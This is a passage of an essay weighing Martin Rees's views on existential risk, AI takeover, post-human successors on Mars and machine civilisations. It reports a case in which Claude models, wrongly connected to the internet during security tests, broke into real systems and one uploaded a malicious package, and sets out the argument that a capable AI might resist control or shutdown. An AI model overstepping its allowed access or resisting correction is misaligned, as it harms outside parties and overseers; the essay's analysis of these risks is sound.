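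Rees's recent statements are similar. Kundu reports in *TL;DR Shorts* that in November 2024 Rees considered the hype about AI exaggerated and thought we should worry about things going wrong rather than about a takeover by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in almost every field. On *Keen On America*, some time after October 2024, he was "very skeptical" about takeover. According to Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026), his worst fears are an engineered pandemic and the breakdown of global electricity and internet networks.

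According to the CSER podcast summary, by contrast, he considers AI one of the foremost existential risks. The two positions are compatible if he thinks the main danger of AI is that it makes other dangers worse. He told Carroll that AI helps cyberattackers, and he told Physics Today that the potential impact of a catastrophe is growing as AI and biotechnology advance.

Rees doubts that AI will take over, partly because he expects it to advance quickly and then level off, as passenger aircraft did after the jumbo jet. In 2020 he mentioned a computer that had won a television quiz but reportedly could not say whether a shoebox was bigger than Mount Everest. That example is badly out of date, and AI progress had not levelled off by late 2026. He also told Carroll that we don't know what motives an AI would have.

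Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, takes the threat of takeover much more seriously. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10% to 20%. The usual argument for this fear is that, whatever goal an AI is pursuing, it will generally do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. A sufficiently capable AI might therefore resist human control as a means to its goal, even if it didn't hate people or have human emotions. This could happen without anyone misusing the AI, so Rees's comparison with other technologies does not answer the argument.

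Other researchers' estimates vary widely. Yetman reports that in 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99% or more. Axios adds that there is no scientific way to work out these odds, and that some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation. These figures are judgements, as Rees's is, and they often refer to different events.

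The 2026 evidence on biology is mildly reassuring. Hong and colleagues (February 2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. The result is relevant to one of the barriers GovAI identified, practical skill, which a future AI might teach. But AI models have improved a lot since mid-2025, and a trial with novices doesn't measure how much the models would help a trained biologist.

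The evidence on control is less comforting. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it judged the behaviour misaligned, or at odds with what the developers wanted, because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

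A human mistake on an open network is close to what Rees means by things going wrong, and none of these cases amounts to a takeover. But misuse does not fully explain them, because the models carried on despite signs that they had left the simulation. Rees's ranking is reasonable for the harms possible now but much harder to defend over several decades, because it depends on people keeping control of far more capable systems, and he gives little reason to expect that.

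### Security, privacy and freedom

Stopping a lone biologist would probably mean watching many innocent people. Rees told Physics Today that he worries about "how to eliminate the risk without intrusive surveillance". If one in a million people with the relevant training were dangerous, a monitoring system that found that person but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag about 10,000 innocent people for every dangerous one.

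Rees expects a growing conflict between security, privacy and liberty, and he doubts that countries will resolve it the same way. He told Carroll that China would probably care more about security and less about privacy than the United States, with Europe somewhere in between. That would make global rules hard to agree on, let alone enforce.

His own proposals are fairly modest. He and Pinker see a case for better security and independent monitoring at laboratories that study lethal pathogens. Rees would try to ban intrinsically dangerous research, though he admits that bans are hard to enforce globally. He notes that governments can slow a field by controlling its funding. If an experiment carries a remote risk of catastrophe, he wants people with no stake in the experiment to assess it. He told the Carnegie Council that problems such as health, energy and water shortages may need international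 authorities similar to the World Health Organization.

He also wants governments to make difficult decisions before a disaster happens. In a pandemic, for example, they might have to decide whether to shut down mobile phones, which spread panic and rumour but also information. He thinks Japan evacuated too many people after the Fukushima nuclear accident, and that cities should have radiation guidelines before they need them.

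Rees thinks the response to climate change should include research, not just emissions cuts. Britain produces only about 1% of the world's emissions, so reaching zero would make little direct difference. But if British research made clean energy and storage cheaper, countries such as India could avoid building more coal-fired power stations.

Rees believes scientists can often achieve more by persuading the public than by advising ministers, because politicians tend to think about the next election. His example is the television series *Blue Planet II*, which showed the damage plastic does in the oceans and built support for limits on its use.

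None of these measures would give complete protection, but they can still be useful. In the model above, halving the number of capable people from 1,000 to 500 reduces the risk over 97 years from about 62% to 38%. Public pressure may be harder to create than it is over plastic waste, because television can show an albatross feeding plastic to its chick but has no footage of a laboratory accident that hasn't happened yet.

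## Post-human and inorganic successors

Rees hopes that governments on Earth will regulate genetic modification and implants, but he doesn't expect their rules to reach Mars. He thinks settlers there may redesign their bodies until they become a new species. He also describes a second route, in which electronic minds surpass organic ones. The two routes could merge, because the settlers might eventually download themselves into machines.

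### Settlers on Mars

Rees thinks robots have removed most of the practical case for sending people into space. In an interview for UK Parliament, he said only people with a high appetite for risk should go, with private funding. He and the astrophysicist Mario Livio argue in Nautilus' *If Aliens Exist, Here's How We'll Find Them* that private companies can run cheaper missions, with far more risk than Western governments could impose on publicly funded astronauts. By 2100, thrill-seekers may have bases on Mars. Few others would follow, since nowhere else in the solar system is as mild as even the Antarctic or the top of Everest.

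Human bodies are poorly suited to Mars. Its gravity is about 38% of Earth's, and its thin atmosphere gives little protection from radiation. Rees argues that settlers will have a much stronger reason than anyone on Earth to modify themselves or their children, and that regulators will be too far away to stop them. He expects them to use gene editing and implants, and their descendants might spread far beyond the solar system.

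The economist Robin Hanson doubts that post-human change would start on Mars. In *On the Future by Rees*, his Overcoming Bias review of Rees's 2018 book, he argues that people and firms gain from being near one another, so most economic activity will stay on Earth until the planet fills up. He adds that modifications that make settlers more capable would also give people on Earth a competitive advantage. Hanson suspects Rees of reassuring readers that they can avoid post-human change by staying on Earth.

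Regulators may also have more power over Mars than Rees allows. A young colony would depend on Earth for ships, spare parts and medicines, and the suppliers could attach conditions. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for what their private companies do in space. A few hundred adventurers would also struggle to do advanced genetic research, so they would probably import techniques already developed on Earth. These technologies are therefore less likely to first become powerful on Mars, though people might use them most freely there.

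### Secular intelligent design

Rees calls the process behind both routes "secular intelligent design". Creationists use "intelligent design" for the claim that a designer, usually God, shaped living things, but Rees's designers are humans, post-humans or machines. Mind Matters' *Noted Astronomer Envisions Cyborgs on Mars* (2018) quotes him as calling this "a fundamentally new development", because natural selection produced everything from the first simple life to us. In his interview with The Naked Scientists, he used the phrase for machines that design better machines.

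Natural selection works on variations that arise whether or not they are useful. The ones that help an organism reproduce become more common, and every intermediate form has to survive. A designer can start with a goal, copy a part from an unrelated design, and go through several failed prototypes.

This freedom speeds up design more than short generations do. The million years that Rees allows for a new species to evolve would hold 40,000 human generations of 25 years each. If machines were redesigned every two years, three centuries would hold only 150 designs. To produce the same amount of change, each design would have to match about 270 generations of natural selection.

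Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, while a designer can aim for something else, such as curiosity or obedience. But a designer can make mistakes, so the result may not be what anyone wanted.

### Limits of brains and machines

Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, argues that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of organic brains, that we may already be close to those limits, and that electronic computers do not face them. He offers little evidence, but basic biology supports him. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the energy a resting body uses. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while chips switch billions of times a second. A larger brain would need more food and longer connections, and the mother's pelvis limits how large a baby's head can be at birth.

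Some of these limits could be changed or worked around. The gene editing that Rees expects on Mars could also alter brains, and people already get around the limits of a single brain by writing things down and dividing up work.

Computers also have physical limits. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, this minimum is about a hundredth of its value at room temperature, which may be why Rees and Livio suggest that machines could think more easily far from any star. Today's chips release far more heat than the minimum, so engineers can still improve them considerably. Rees's premise is therefore good evidence that machines can do much more calculation than brains, but it doesn't show that more calculation produces better ideas.

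Rees also argues that machines need no biosphere and might prefer weightlessness, which would let them build enormous structures. Space probes have worked for decades without air. But a vacuum makes cooling difficult, because a machine there can lose heat only by radiating it. A surface at room temperature radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than two square kilometres of radiating surface.

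Manufacturing is a bigger obstacle. Chip factories need very pure water, many specialised chemicals and suppliers in dozens of countries. Until machines can reproduce all of this themselves, they will depend on people, and therefore indirectly on the biosphere.

Interstellar travel gives machines a clearer advantage. Rees told the journalist Matt Warren that the journeys would take too long for "mortal minds and bodies". At the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, about 17 kilometres a second, a trip to the nearest star would take around 75,000 years. A machine could switch itself off for most of that time, but cosmic rays would damage its electronics. It would have to keep repairing itself for far longer than any machine has lasted. Rees and Livio also mention the possibility of transmitting DNA, which might allow organic life to travel without living passengers.

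The two astrophysicists estimate that colonising the galaxy with known propellants would take less time than has passed since the Cambrian explosion, about 500 million years ago, when most of the main animal groups appeared. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so crossing it in that time would require an average speed of about 60 kilometres a second, including stops. That is ambitious, at three and a half times the speed of Voyager 1, but it needs no new physics.

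### Solving and understanding

Rees expects machines to do more than calculate. He wrote in 2015 that non-biological brains may have insights as far beyond us as string theory is beyond a mouse, and that machines will understand the world most fully. AI's mathematical results in 2026 allow a first test of this claim.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checkers the next day.

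Nobody has produced a version that people can read. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at 50 pages a day would take nearly 14 years.

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published two months earlier, presented a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then simplify until students could learn them. We know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but no human can yet explain why.

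The proof doesn't show whether Claude has insight, because proof-checkers confirm only that each step follows from the ones before it. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can "ask powerful questions" or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability.

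Other researchers doubt that solving and understanding will remain distinct. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), the postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan asks why we should expect AI to become extremely good at proving theorems without understanding them. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully understood, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb.

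Nguyen's example also shows that a human reading the Riemann proof is in a different position from Rees's mouse, which can't follow any of string theory. A mathematician who knows Lean can follow any single step of the proof, but there are too many steps to follow them all. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that human experts had also unpacked an AI proof of a weaker statement. So the results show that machines can find proofs too long for us to survey, but not that they have ideas we can't grasp. Better evidence of such ideas would be a concept that an AI used to solve many different problems and that mathematicians still couldn't grasp after years of explanation.

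### Centuries or years

Rees told Warren in 2017 that machines would quite likely take over "within a few centuries". In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, he and Livio suggest it may take only one or two centuries. In remarks on Michigan Tech's website, he allowed for perhaps another thousand years.

Many forecasts made in 2026 are much shorter. Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, wrote in November that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He expects AI to speed up AI research, which would produce better AI that speeds up the research further. As evidence that this has begun, he cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

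In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel hosted on 27 November, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance that such a feedback loop would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. Erdil doubts that AI researchers could make such rapid progress with a fixed supply of computing power, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development down.

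These forecasts describe different events, since matching human experts is not the same as replacing humanity. But Rees and Livio write of humans being "overtaken or transcended", which is close to what Patel expects. Even Erdil's median is only 14 years away.

Rees, who doubts that AI will take over soon, can reply that both decades and centuries are less than a millionth of the time ahead. His picture of the far future would still hold, but the timing could change which route comes first. If Erdil is right, full automation will arrive about 60 years before 2100, by which time Rees and Livio think there may be bases on Mars. Machines would then surpass humans on Earth, where Rees and Livio "certainly wouldn't wish for" such rapid changes.

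### What alien signals would come from

Rees applies the same sequence to other planets. Some stars are more than a billion years older than the Sun, so life around them could have had a long head start. If intelligent species usually build machines that outlast them, we would be unlikely to find aliens during their short organic phase.

If an organic civilisation lasts 10,000 years and its machines last a billion, a random moment in this history has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling in the organic phase. Any signal we detected would therefore probably come from machines. Rees and Livio think it would more likely be a by-product, or even a malfunction, than a message we could decode. They recommend looking for waste heat from huge energy-collecting structures and small alien probes in our solar system, as well as radio signals.

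The result depends on more than how long each phase lasts. Let f be the fraction of civilisations that leave long-lived machines, and let d be the chance of detecting the machines in any year compared with the chance of detecting an organic civilisation. The odds that a signal comes from machines are then:

f × d × (machine lifetime ÷ organic lifetime)

Nobody knows the value of f or d. If both are 1%, the odds are still 10 to 1 in favour of machines. If f is 1% but the machines are so quiet that d is one in a million, the odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour of organic aliens.

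If machine civilisations last for billions of years, it is more puzzling that we have seen none of them. This is a version of the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who reportedly asked where everybody was. Rees and Livio answer that natural selection favours survival, whereas designed machines need not be aggressive and might lead quiet, contemplative lives. However, the quieter these machines are, the less support there is for Rees and Livio's claim that a signal would come from them.

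Hanson doubts that much life is hiding in this way, because he thinks active, growing life has strong competitive advantages and should look noticeably different from dead matter. Natural selection could continue among designed machines, since it needs only things that copy themselves, vary and differ in how well they copy. The machines that gather material and copy themselves fastest would become the most common, unless something kept every copy under control.

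A few exceptions would also be enough to make the galaxy look busy. If 1,000 civilisations had produced machines, and each had a 1% chance of producing expansionist ones, the chance that none did so would be about 1 in 23,000.

Rees accepts that there may be no aliens to detect, because intelligence could be extremely rare. His inference concerns only the probable source of a signal if we received one. It also raises the reference-class problem again, because we are living in the brief organic phase that he thinks we would be lucky to catch elsewhere.

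### Whether succession would be a loss

Rees thinks that whether we should welcome machine successors depends on whether they are conscious. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a being that behaves as if it were conscious but has no inner experience. He and Livio write that the post-human future would seem "rather bleak" if our successors were zombies, but that we should welcome their dominance if they were conscious.

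Rees is unsure whether such machines would be conscious. In 2015 he wrote that once robots could interpret their surroundings as well as we do, we would have no more reason to call them zombies than to call other people zombies. He has since been more cautious, and told The Naked Scientists that we don't know whether they would be conscious. This caution is justified, since we believe other people are conscious partly because they have brains like ours, and a robot would share only our behaviour. That behaviour may be poor evidence, because developers train language models on human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings that a model could reproduce without having any.

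Rees returned to the subject in *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside* (2025), an interview with Daniel Faggella for The Trajectory. In Faggella's summary, Rees sees humanity as a stepping stone to minds that design their own successors, and thinks the real tragedy would be wasting the chance of a more diverse future, not losing our species. This fits Rees's concern for future generations if machines count among them. But the wording is Faggella's, and Rees's own forecast is gentler. He told the Academy of Achievement that people would plausibly continue as humans on Earth while life beyond it evolved by its own design.

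Consciousness alone would not make successors worth having. A conscious being can be cruel, spend a billion years on something pointless, or be miserable. Rees and Livio say they have "absolutely no idea" what would motivate autonomous machines, and Rees has warned that an AI might treat humans as an encumbrance. If we can't know what successors would want, their being conscious is not a good reason to welcome their rule.

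People alive now also have claims of their own. Most of us think it would be wrong to kill someone to make room for a happier person, and doing this to many people would be no better. Hanson notes that many people strongly reject Rees's view of succession, and he thinks Rees should have answered them.

This objection is weaker if the change is slow and voluntary. If parents chose small modifications for their children over many centuries, post-humans could replace humans without anyone being pushed aside. The objection is much stronger if machines take control within years. Downloading, in which people would become the machines, may not avoid the problem. A computer could copy your memories while you were still alive, and the copy would then seem to be someone else.

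Rees's timescales are a reason not to hurry. Humanity might never be able to take back control from machines that turned out to be zombies, whereas spending a thousand years learning how to detect consciousness would use up only a millionth of a billion-year future. But waiting is also risky. Rees gives even odds of a disaster this century, and if the yearly risk stayed the same, at least one disaster on the scale he fears would almost certainly happen within a thousand years, though he expects that people would survive it.
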